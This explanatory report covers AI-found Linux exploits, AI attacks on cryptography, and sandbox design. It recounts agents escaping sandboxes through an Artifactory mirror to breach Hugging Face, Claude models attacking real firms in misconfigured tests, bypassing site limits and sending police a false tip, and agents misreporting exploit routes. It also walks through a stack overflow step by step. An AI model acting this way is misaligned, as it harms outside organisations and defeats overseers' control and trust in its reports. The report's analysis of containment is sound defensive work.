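The run cost $1,213,430 in model use, or about $1,280 per flaw. A run in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 166 such exploits for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. The newer model found more than five times as many with more than twice the budget, which is about 2.4 times as many per dollar.

The earlier comparison of kernels used an invented rate of one exploitable flaw per 50,000 lines. This run found one per 42,000 lines of the whole kernel, even though the agents ignored 93% of the code. The true rate must be higher, since the run will not have found every flaw.

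All 948 exploits achieve local privilege escalation. "Local" means that the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine, for example through a student account on a university server. "Privilege escalation" means that the exploit turns this limited access into the unlimited rights of the administrator, known as root. As Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) points out, such an exploit doesn't by itself let anyone in from the internet. The attacker first needs another way in, such as a stolen password or a flaw in a web application, but the exploit then removes the barrier that would have confined the damage to one account. An AI agent that runs under a limited account on a Linux server already has the local access that such an exploit requires.

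OpenAI concludes that a limited account on an unpatched system is effectively as good as root access for an attacker with resources. Its tests support this for the standard desktop version of Linux that the target machines ran. The agents also attacked a version with fewer exposed features, where they produced only 21 exploits, at about $1,570 each. Removing features greatly reduced the number of ways in but did not make each one much more expensive to find.

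The agents' own reports were not always accurate. In an early run they reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had reached root through an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. OpenAI then added an independent check. This kind of error hardly matters to an attacker, who can use any route to root, but a defender who repaired only the assigned flaw would leave open the one the exploit had used.

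Many of the flaws were also already known. By the end of the ten-day analysis, Linux developers had repaired 61 of them, had prepared repairs for 43 more and were discussing another 299 in public, which together make up 43% of the total. Other people were evidently finding the same flaws. This makes the achievement somewhat smaller, but it also increases the danger because some of those people may be attackers.

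TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* makes the fair point that OpenAI's account reads partly like marketing. OpenAI values the 948 exploits at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, based on the prizes hacking contests pay for such exploits, and compares its own costs with that figure. But contests pay so much because these exploits are rare, and no contest would buy hundreds at that price.

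### Attacks in the world

In these experiments, a developer pays for the computing and no defender responds. Criminals have smaller budgets and usually weaker models, but they need only one victim who is slow to update their software.

The number of published software flaws is growing quickly. According to TechSpot (2026), the number of security flaws repaired per Linux release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 helped to uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects. For software in general, Google figures cited by Enter.co show that disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. These figures count discoveries, many of which lead to repairs rather than attacks.

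A group of Linux flaws from spring 2026 shows how AI-assisted discovery can be connected to real attacks. Copy Fail, which became public on 29 April, lets a 732-byte script give a limited account root access. Researchers disclosed several similar flaws in the following weeks, and VulnCheck (2026), a security company, says that people found many of these exploits with AI assistance. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists Copy Fail as actively exploited and a related flaw, Dirty Frag, as not exploited, but Techzine reports attacks using both. Even in confirmed attacks, the attackers may not have used AI, since anyone could download the script.

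The clearest evidence that an attacker used AI comes from AI companies, which can read their customers' requests. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool Claude Code to steal data and extort victims, an early example covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Company records can establish what happened in one case but not how common such attacks are, because an attacker who runs an open model on a private machine leaves no records with any company.

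In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). This was a forecast, and some of the signatories sell AI or protection against it. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The agency found their methods faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

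The most striking figure comes from Japan, but the evidence linking it to AI is the weakest. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. That is about eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but breach reports record what an organisation lost, and the victim often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the attack. A single break-in at a shared supplier could also lead to reports from many of its customers.

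The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*. A campaign can target a power company without getting into its systems or switching off the power.

AI probably increased the number of attacks in autumn 2026, though nobody has measured by how much. There is little evidence that criminals were using long chains of unknown flaws like those in the laboratory tests. They seem mostly to have exploited known weaknesses more quickly, which is a greater danger to organisations that patch slowly than to those that patch quickly.

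### Attacks on the mathematics

Most cryptography has no proof of security that holds however intelligent the attacker is. It relies on the assumption that certain calculations would take impossibly long, and the main evidence for this is that experts have searched for shortcuts for decades without finding any. An AI that is better at mathematics than those experts might find one.

Mythos Preview found cryptographic weaknesses in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One of its targets was HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, which could in principle break the signature schemes in common use. The model worked for about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* (2026) reports that the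 attack reduced the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US competition for new standards the next day, before anyone depended on it.

The model also sped up a known attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data with a shared key. This result applies only to a weakened version with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10, so it does not threaten real systems.

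Some of these results are easier to trust than others, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026). Anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the secret key, but nobody can run the AES attack to the end, so experts have to check the reasoning. A computer-checked proof helps, though a person still has to check that it proves the right theorem.

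Anthropic's next result, published on 30 November, is even harder to test. It concerns module lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* reports that the attack would need a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe, and would be slower than existing attacks. Yael Tauman Kalai, one of 21 cryptographers who reviewed the work with Anthropic, says that nothing has changed for real-world security, but that cryptographers should think very hard about the assumptions they rely on.

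Google DeepMind's agents, guided by human experts, worked on cryptography closer to what people have used. In early November, they found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*. RSA is a signature and encryption scheme whose security depends on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. One weakness gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. Engineers have long recommended longer keys, but old equipment may still accept the short ones.

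The most serious findings have been published in the least detail. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithm, but said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which they urge everyone to adopt. Those standards replace RSA and elliptic-curve schemes, so the weaknesses are probably in one or both of these. A mathematical flaw in an algorithm affects every program that uses it, even one proven to implement it correctly.

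### Should the research continue?

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research and to continue it only in small teams that coordinate closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. In the same article, Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery, but he saw no immediate danger. The NSA spoke of a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

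The companies agreed to part of what the agency wanted. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and strengthened the safeguards meant to stop their models from helping with new attacks. But they did not announce a pause in testing, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) interprets their statement as confirming that the tests continue.

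They cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won computing's Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing down the research. She argues that cryptography has become trustworthy through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

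Her second argument is the stronger one in this case. A pause at two American companies would protect the public only if nobody else was close to the same result, and at least two had already reached it separately. The argument about openness applies less well to findings that the companies keep secret, because outside experts can't examine them. Organisations that don't know which algorithm is weak also can't decide which systems to replace first. Yet attackers who learned even the algorithm's name would know where to direct their own models. Keeping the details secret for a limited time seems a reasonable compromise if defenders use that time to replace the old schemes.

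### If a signature scheme failed

An attacker who could work out private keys from the matching public keys could sign a malicious update as if it came from the software's real publisher, and computers would install it. The repaired Notepad++ updater would accept the forgery, because both of its checks depend on signatures. Forged firmware would pass the check at start-up. The attacker could also impersonate a bank's website, log in to servers that identify administrators by their keys, and produce false evidence about which software a machine is running.

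Some defences would survive. AES would still protect data between parties who already shared a secret key, and a kernel that was already running would still keep programs apart. An old signature would still be useful if someone had kept a reliable record of when it was made. But if the method that two computers used to agree on a secret key failed, an attacker who had recorded their encrypted traffic years earlier could read it.

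To replace a cryptographic scheme, an organisation has to find every place that uses it, including equipment from suppliers that may no longer exist. Both ends of each connection need new software, and the organisation has to issue new keys and certificates. The new signatures can also be far larger, which is a problem for small devices and slow networks. The smallest in the main post-quantum standard takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve scheme. Engineers also have to switch off the old scheme, or an attacker may be able to make two machines go back to it.

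Publishers also have to switch to the new signature scheme before attackers can break the old one. A computer accepts the update that introduces the new scheme because the publisher signed it with the old one. Once attackers can forge signatures under the old scheme, the computer can no longer tell that update from a malicious one. A publisher can gain some protection against a mistake in the new scheme's mathematics by signing with both schemes and having computers require both signatures, since an attacker would then have to break both.

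Green, quoted in Willison (2026), considers this a good moment for AI to become skilled at breaking codes, because the move to post-quantum schemes is already under way and designers can still reject weak candidates. HAWK's withdrawal supports his argument. But the US published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and companies have only recently begun to deploy them, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own move several years from now but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (2026), sees the main exposure in older systems whose owners are not ready to change their cryptography. If the key that such a device uses to check its firmware is permanently fixed in a chip, no update can change it,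 and the owner has to buy a new device.

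## How can an AI system be isolated, and how well has isolation held?

To contain an AI agent, developers need a stronger barrier than a limited account on a Linux server. They usually give the agent a sandbox, an enclosed environment where it can work without affecting anything else. The model typically runs on other servers and sends its commands into the sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that execute a model's actions, such as editing a presentation.

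### From a process to an air gap

Sandboxes differ mainly in what the program inside shares with its surroundings, which matters because the program can attack anything it shares. The table lists the types of sandbox from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What the program shares | What must work correctly | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process (one running program with its own memory) | Kernel, hardware, and the user's files and network | Kernel, processor and the account's permissions | Almost none |
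| Container (processes with a private view of files and network) | Kernel and hardware | Kernel, processor and the container's settings | Little speed, some setting up |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor and hardware | Hypervisor, the devices it simulates, processor and firmware | Memory for another kernel, slower disk and network access |
| Separate physical machine | Network, building and staff | Network equipment and every service the machine can reach | A whole machine, even when idle |
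| Network with a one-way link | One link, in one direction | The link's hardware, and the absence of any other connection | No replies or confirmations |
| Network with no outside connection | Removable media and the people who carry them | Staff discipline, and no forgotten cable or wireless card | People move updates and results by hand |

A Linux container is a group of processes with extra restrictions. The kernel gives the group its own list of files, its own network addresses and a limit on memory. The container looks like a private computer from the inside, but a program that opens a file there calls the same kernel code as every other program on the machine. The kernel also keeps the records that define what each container can access. A program that exploits a kernel flaw to run its own code in kernel mode can ignore or rewrite those records and then enter every other container on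 the machine.

Containers share a kernel, so each is exposed to every kernel flaw that a program inside it can reach. Engineers can put some of these flaws out of reach by blocking requests to the kernel that a container rarely needs. One advantage of sharing is that a single kernel update repairs all the containers at once.

In a virtual machine, the same kernel flaw gives the attacker control of only that virtual machine. Escaping it takes a second flaw, in the hypervisor or in the simulated disks and network cards it provides, and a hypervisor can be much smaller than Linux. Ordinary calculation usually runs only slightly slower in a virtual machine. A conventional virtual machine can take many seconds to start, but stripped-down versions called microVMs start in a fraction of a second, so it is practical to use a new one for every task. Virtual machines on the same computer still share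 its hardware, so Rowhammer and timing leaks remain possible.

A separate physical machine also removes those, as long as nobody else's programs run on it, but the network remains. The machine also needs care when it changes hands, because altered firmware can remain after the disk is wiped.

A one-way link is usually an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so no software flaw can make data flow backwards. A power station might use one to send readings out, so that engineers can watch the turbines but nobody outside can send a command. A link used to contain an AI would point inwards, carrying software and questions to the AI and nothing back. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to send everything several times or add error correction.

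An "air-gapped" system has no connection to outside networks, but its isolation still depends on the people who use it. The Stuxnet malware, which became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection. It probably arrived on a USB stick.

Few organisations isolate all their systems. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) divide an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management. The access zone is meant to handle connections to outside networks, but they note that the storage zone often exchanges data with outside systems too.

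### An agent that installs packages and runs tests

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to repair a program, install the packages the program depends on, and run its tests. This work is ordinary for an agent but requires more access than one might expect.

| Access the agent needs | What it opens | How to narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Run any code, since tests are programs | Every flaw that code in the sandbox can reach | A virtual machine that the operator deletes after the task |
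| Read and change the project's files | Passwords left in the files, tests altered so that they always pass, code that later runs on a developer's laptop | A copy without passwords, and a review before changes go back |
| Fetch packages | Strangers' code, some of which runs during installation, and a route by which requests can leave | An internal copy of the package registry, with approved versions only |
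| Use an account on that internal registry | Anything else the account allows, such as storing files that other agents can read | A separate read-only account for each agent |
| Exchange messages with the model | An outside connection, and a key that others could misuse | Access to one address, with the key kept outside the sandbox |
| Hand over its results | Whatever people or programs then do with them | A check before anyone relies on them |

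The narrower versions of isolation slow work down and make it less convenient. A developer who needs a package that was published this morning has to wait for someone to approve it, and a team with a deadline will be tempted to approve everything.

The internal package registry, or mirror, complicates isolation because it often connects to both the internet and the agent. That makes it part of the trusted computing base, even though the company probably chose it for convenience and speed. If the agent's needs are predictable, an operator can copy the packages in beforehand and then disconnect the sandbox. But this doesn't cover packages that the agent discovers it needs while working, and the ability to discover such needs is part of an agent's value.

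### A failure of the technology

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same arrangement at OpenAI in the spring of 2026. The company's agents worked in containers, many of them without internet access, and fetched packages from Artifactory, a third-party product that OpenAI ran internally as a mirror. Artifactory could reach the internet to download packages.

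In July, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software, used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet in search of the test's answers. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on 41 production servers, gained root access on at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

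Two of the agents had gained root access to the virtual machine that held their sandbox. One then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through Artifactory, a package service. Stronger container isolation would have made it harder to gain root access, but any sandbox that could use Artifactory would have had the same route to the internet.

OpenAI had several warnings. Agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory in May, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, then blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents found another way out the next day. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made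 it public.

The test gave the agents a reason to look for a way out, because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes. It added independent network controls at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster of machines. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that judgement in hindsight, about a monitor it had improved after studying the incident.

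### Failures of configuration

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth among records the first search had missed.

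All four happened in test environments built by the same partner, a company called Irregular. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open without either knowing, so the models didn't have to break out of anything to use it.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and, according to Anthropic's September assessment, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials exposed by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke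 into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic published its first account, the two organisations it had reached told it they had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company's new rules require sandboxes with no internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model, and testers must keep the keys for it outside the sandbox. They must also verify these settings before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and watch the runs as they happen.

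In a similar case, Meta's Muse Spark model gained internet access during testing and exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems (Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for the access. WUWM (2026) reports that Meta would not give more details of what the model did. According to Fortune (2026), Meta at first promised only to investigate and then publish a full retrospective.

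Google also confirmed that its AI had entered real companies' systems during tests (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, The Indian Express, September 2026).

Meta's incident was comparable to Anthropic's but not to OpenAI's, although Meta compared it with both. As Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explains, someone had left a connection open at Meta and at Anthropic, while at OpenAI an agent exploited an unknown flaw.

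Configuration errors and software flaws need different remedies. A perfect hypervisor would not have prevented any of Anthropic's four incidents, because a virtual machine can still reach the internet if its settings allow it. In OpenAI's case, a review of settings would not have revealed the unknown flaw in Artifactory. But the case also involved poorly chosen permissions. Many of OpenAI's agents shared an account on the mirror that could write files, which let them leave messages for one another. Separate read-only accounts would have closed that channel without any new technology.

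Misconfiguration may well be a more common problem than models breaking through the sandbox boundary. Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations that used its sandbox tools and found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary to reach something outside. It did find that models had made use of various misconfigurations, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic conducted this search itself, and an earlier search had missed a whole set of records.

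Configuration errors are also easier to find, because an engineer can try to reach the outside from inside the sandbox before the agent starts. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

Even then, a setting that was correct may later become wrong. OpenAI warns that gaps often appear when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, said in Infosecurity Magazine that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force while an agent was running.

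### Access that developers gave on purpose

Some incidents did not involve a flaw in the isolation. On 4 August the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic's October report covers milder cases, many of them in evaluations that used the live web. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude models mostly worked around a restriction when they couldn't finish a task as given. One ran commands on a university's server to complete a calculation. Another submitted a real government form after the practice copy became unavailable. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked it as spam, but Anthropic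 took two months to discover what had happened, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, and stopped some public evaluations or moved them offline. As a result, it can't measure how its models behave on the live web, where many customers will use them.

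### Something has to come out

A computer that passes nothing to the outside world is safe but useless. An AI system is useful only if someone reads its answers, runs its code or follows its plans. The output then takes effect with that person's permissions, which the sandbox doesn't restrict.

Designers can limit how much information an isolated AI system sends out by restricting it to a fixed set of answers. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice among 1,000 approved suppliers carries at most about ten. Such limits make it hard to smuggle out anything large, including a copy of the model weights. But they don't ensure that the answer is true, and a wrong one-bit answer about whether a bridge will hold could cause a disaster.

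Checking the output works best for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to confirm. If an AI says it has split a huge number into two factors, anyone can check by multiplying them. A program can check a mathematical proof line by line, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. Ordinary software is harder to check, because tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Expert reviewers missed a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that was, as far as anyone knows, an honest mistake. An AI trying to hide a flaw could choose one that reviewers were especially likely to miss. The only way to test advice about business or politics may be to follow it.

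An AI monitor can read far more output than people can, and can also watch what an agent does inside the sandbox. Anthropic tested several such monitors on its three main incidents. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Others, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it accepted that the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation, but by September it thought their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it.

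These difficulties support the case for making the system itself trustworthy. Anthropic thinks that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but it also argues that Claude should behave well when other defences fail. A trustworthy agent would stop if it found an open connection that its instructions said was closed. It would also be safer when given real access, which an agent needs to do the work most paying customers want.

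The evidence so far suggests that developers can improve this behaviour but can't yet rely on it. In an Anthropic test with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. The research model that stopped its attack on its own may have done so by chance, since it continued in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from points in the same record.

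Suppose, as an invented example, that one test run in a thousand has both an open connection and an impossible task, which makes 141 dangerous runs in 141,006. A model that attacks in 80% of those runs would cause about 113 incidents, and one that attacks in 30% would cause about 42. If an automatic check caught 99 of every 100 faulty set-ups, even the worse model would cause only about one. For a test that needs no internet access, the check is clearly the better use of effort at present. It does nothing for an agent that needs the internet to do its job, where a 30% attack rate would still have its full effect.

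Developers have to test a model before they know whether it is trustworthy, so they need a sandbox that will contain it if it is not. Sandboxed tests may also give misleading results. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting from these results what the same models would do to a real company.

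## What do memory safety and capabilities prevent?

A sandbox can fail if the software at its boundary has a flaw. Much of that software is written in C and C++, which let a faulty program write outside its own memory. Most of the flaws that Mythos Preview reported in April 2026 were errors of this kind. Memory safety rules out these errors, and capabilities limit what an attacker can reach through the flaws that remain.

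### From an overflow to a takeover

Suppose a server written in C asks visitors for a name and reserves 16 bytes of memory, called a buffer, to hold it. The buffer is on the stack, where a program keeps the working data of the function it is running. The stack also holds the return address, which determines where the processor continues when the function ends. Here, the return address starts 8 bytes after the end of the buffer.

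1. An attacker sends a "name" of 32 bytes.
2. The function copies all 32 bytes, because C doesn't compare the length of the name with the size of the buffer.
3. The first 16 bytes fill the buffer, the next 8 overwrite whatever follows it, and the last 8 replace the return address.
4. The function ends, and the processor jumps to the address that the attacker sent.

The attacker now decides which instructions the server runs, and they run with all the server's permissions. Modern systems make this harder. They load programs at random addresses, so the attacker doesn't know where to jump, and they put a secret number in front of the return address and check that the number hasn't changed. But a second flaw that leaks memory can reveal both the addresses and the number.

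Another common error is use after free, in which a program gives back a piece of memory but keeps a pointer to it (a variable that holds its address). If the program later stores something else there, such as a list of administrators, writing through the old pointer can change it.

Rust, a memory-safe language, stores a buffer's length with its address. The copy in step 2 would check the length and stop the server with an error, so the attacker could crash the server but not control it. Rust also prevents use after free before the program runs. Each piece of memory has one owner, and other parts of the program can only borrow it. The compiler, which translates the programmer's code into instructions for the processor, rejects any program in which a borrowed reference might outlast the memory it refers to.

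### What happened when Android adopted Rust

Google's phone operating system, Android, is the best-documented large test of this approach. Google concentrated on writing new code in memory-safe languages because rewriting old code is expensive. According to the security company ThreatDown, the number of vulnerabilities caused by memory errors fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

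Android contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Android's historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The comparison somewhat favours Rust, because people have had many more years to search the older code. The figures also predate Mythos Preview, and better tools may find more flaws in both. But if Android's Rust had the same rate as its C and C++, it would contain about 5,000 such flaws, and searchers are unlikely to have missed nearly all of them.

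The one flaw was a buffer overflow in a program for reading images, and Google repaired it before release. It was possible because Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe", where they can follow pointers that the compiler can't check and call functions written in C. Operating systems need such code to control hardware. An error there can corrupt memory that all the safe code relies on, so the whole program is guaranteed to be memory-safe only if the unsafe parts are correct.

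About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is unsafe. At the historical rate for C, those lines would contain about 200 memory flaws. Vander Stoep suggests that they contain fewer because reviewers give them extra attention and because an unsafe block keeps most of Rust's checks. As a second defence, Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, surrounds large buffers with inaccessible pages, so the overflow would have caused a crash instead of a takeover.

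Google also found that reviewers spent about 25% less time on changes written in Rust than on changes in C++, and that developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

### Capabilities and the confused deputy

Memory safety stops a program from misusing addresses, but the program may still have far more access than it needs. In 1966 Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described an operating system that gives each computation a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants specified rights over it, such as permission to read one file. The operating system keeps the list, so a program can use an entry but can't invent one. From 1970 to 1977 the University of Cambridge ran a project to build the CAP, a computer based on this principle, according to Watson (2024), who helps lead the university's current work on capability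 hardware.

Mark S. Miller, who co-wrote the 2017 argument about AGI, developed the same idea for programming languages. In his object-capability model, a reference to an object is the right to use it. An object can get a reference to another only by creating that object, by receiving the reference at its own creation, or by getting the reference from an object that already has it. There is no general command such as "open any file with this name". The model requires memory safety, because an object that could use arbitrary memory addresses could forge a reference to any other object. Operating systems can apply the same principle, as seL4 does.

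Most systems use permission lists instead. Each file has a list of the accounts that may use it, and a program gets the rights of the account it runs under. Norm Hardy described in 1988 how this can go wrong. A company's compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a system directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

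Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, because it acts for someone else and can be tricked into misusing its own authority. The compiler had no reason to change the bills, which the user had no right to change. With capabilities, the user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and couldn't give it one for the billing file because the user wouldn't have one. The compiler would use its own capability only to write the statistics. Watson calls this the principle of intentional use, under which a program with several privileges must explicitly choose which one to exercise.

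Capabilities also reduce the damage when an attacker takes over a program completely. The table compares typical arrangements.

| Program | What it needs in normal use | What an attacker can reach with permission lists | What an attacker can reach with capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy's compiler | The source file, the output file and the statistics | The whole system directory, including the bills | The same three files |
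| Photo viewer | One photo and a window | Every file in the user's account, and the network | One photo and a window |
| Downloaded package that formats dates | The date to format | Everything the program that uses it can reach | The date to format |

Harm is still possible in the last column. For example, an attacker who controls the compiler could insert a hidden flaw into every program it produces, because the compiler's function is to produce programs.

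With a permission list, an administrator can see who has access to a file and remove someone. It is harder to find out who has access with capabilities, because a program that has one can pass it on. Owners usually deal with this by giving out a go-between that forwards requests to the real resource and that they can switch off later.

An AI assistant that reads and sends email can become a confused deputy if it obeys an instruction hidden in a stranger's message. Capabilities help only if the designer splits up the work, for example by letting one copy of the assistant read incoming mail and another send mail. An assistant with both capabilities can misuse them together.

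### CHERI

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) builds capabilities into the processor. It extends existing instruction sets, the basic commands that a processor understands (Edge, 2025, *CHERI with a Linux on top*). Unlike Rust, which requires programmers to write new code, CHERI can protect much existing C and C++ code.

In an ordinary 64-bit computer, a pointer is just a number. A CHERI pointer has 128 bits, and as InfoQ explains, half of them hold the address and the other half hold information such as bounds and permissions. The hardware also keeps a validity bit for each pointer in a place that programs can't write to directly. Before any instruction reads, writes or jumps through a pointer, the processor checks that

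- the validity bit is set,
- the address is within the bounds,
- the permissions allow this kind of access.

If any check fails, the processor stops the instruction. A program can narrow a pointer's bounds but not widen them, and overwriting any part of a pointer with ordinary data clears its validity bit. In the example of the 16-byte name, the processor would stop the function at the seventeenth byte. Even if an attacker replaced the return address, the new one would be an ordinary number without a validity bit, and the processor would not jump to it.

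Developers have to recompile a program to get this protection. According to the CHERI Alliance's *CHERI basics* (2025), they need to change less than 0.5% of application code, while operating systems and low-level drivers need more work. Code that temporarily stores a pointer as an ordinary integer has to be changed, for example, because the integer has no room for the pointer's bounds. The alliance, which promotes the technology, says it makes a processor about 4% larger, with similar speed and power consumption. Pointers also take up twice as much memory.

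Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) estimates that CHERI, together with protections already in use, would have prevented about 43% of the vulnerabilities reported to the company in 2019. Additional protection against use after free would raise the share to almost 70%. That is a large gain for the effort of recompiling, although nearly a third of the vulnerabilities would remain.

CHERIoT (2026), a project that adapts CHERI to small devices such as sensors, assessed its protection against the research organisation MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness. By its own count, recompiling would stop 6 of them, and its operating system's design would deal with 5 more. It excluded 8 that rarely occur on small devices. The other 6 remain unaddressed, and at least 4 of those concern mistakes in an application's own access rules. The excluded 8 include the top 3 on the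 list, all flaws in web applications. A web server would have to count all 8, which would raise the number of unaddressed types from 6 to 14.

A Cambridge researcher also ran a small test of CHERI against a flaw that an AI found in FreeBSD, an operating system that has a CHERI version. The flaw let an attacker take over a machine remotely. Davis, in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*, reports that the researcher tried the first step of the known attack, an overflow on the stack, on the CHERI version, and the processor stopped it before it could corrupt any memory. The machine crashed, which is much better than a takeover but would still matter in a hospital. Davis is a CHERI developer, and the test covered only one flaw, of the type that CHERI handles best.

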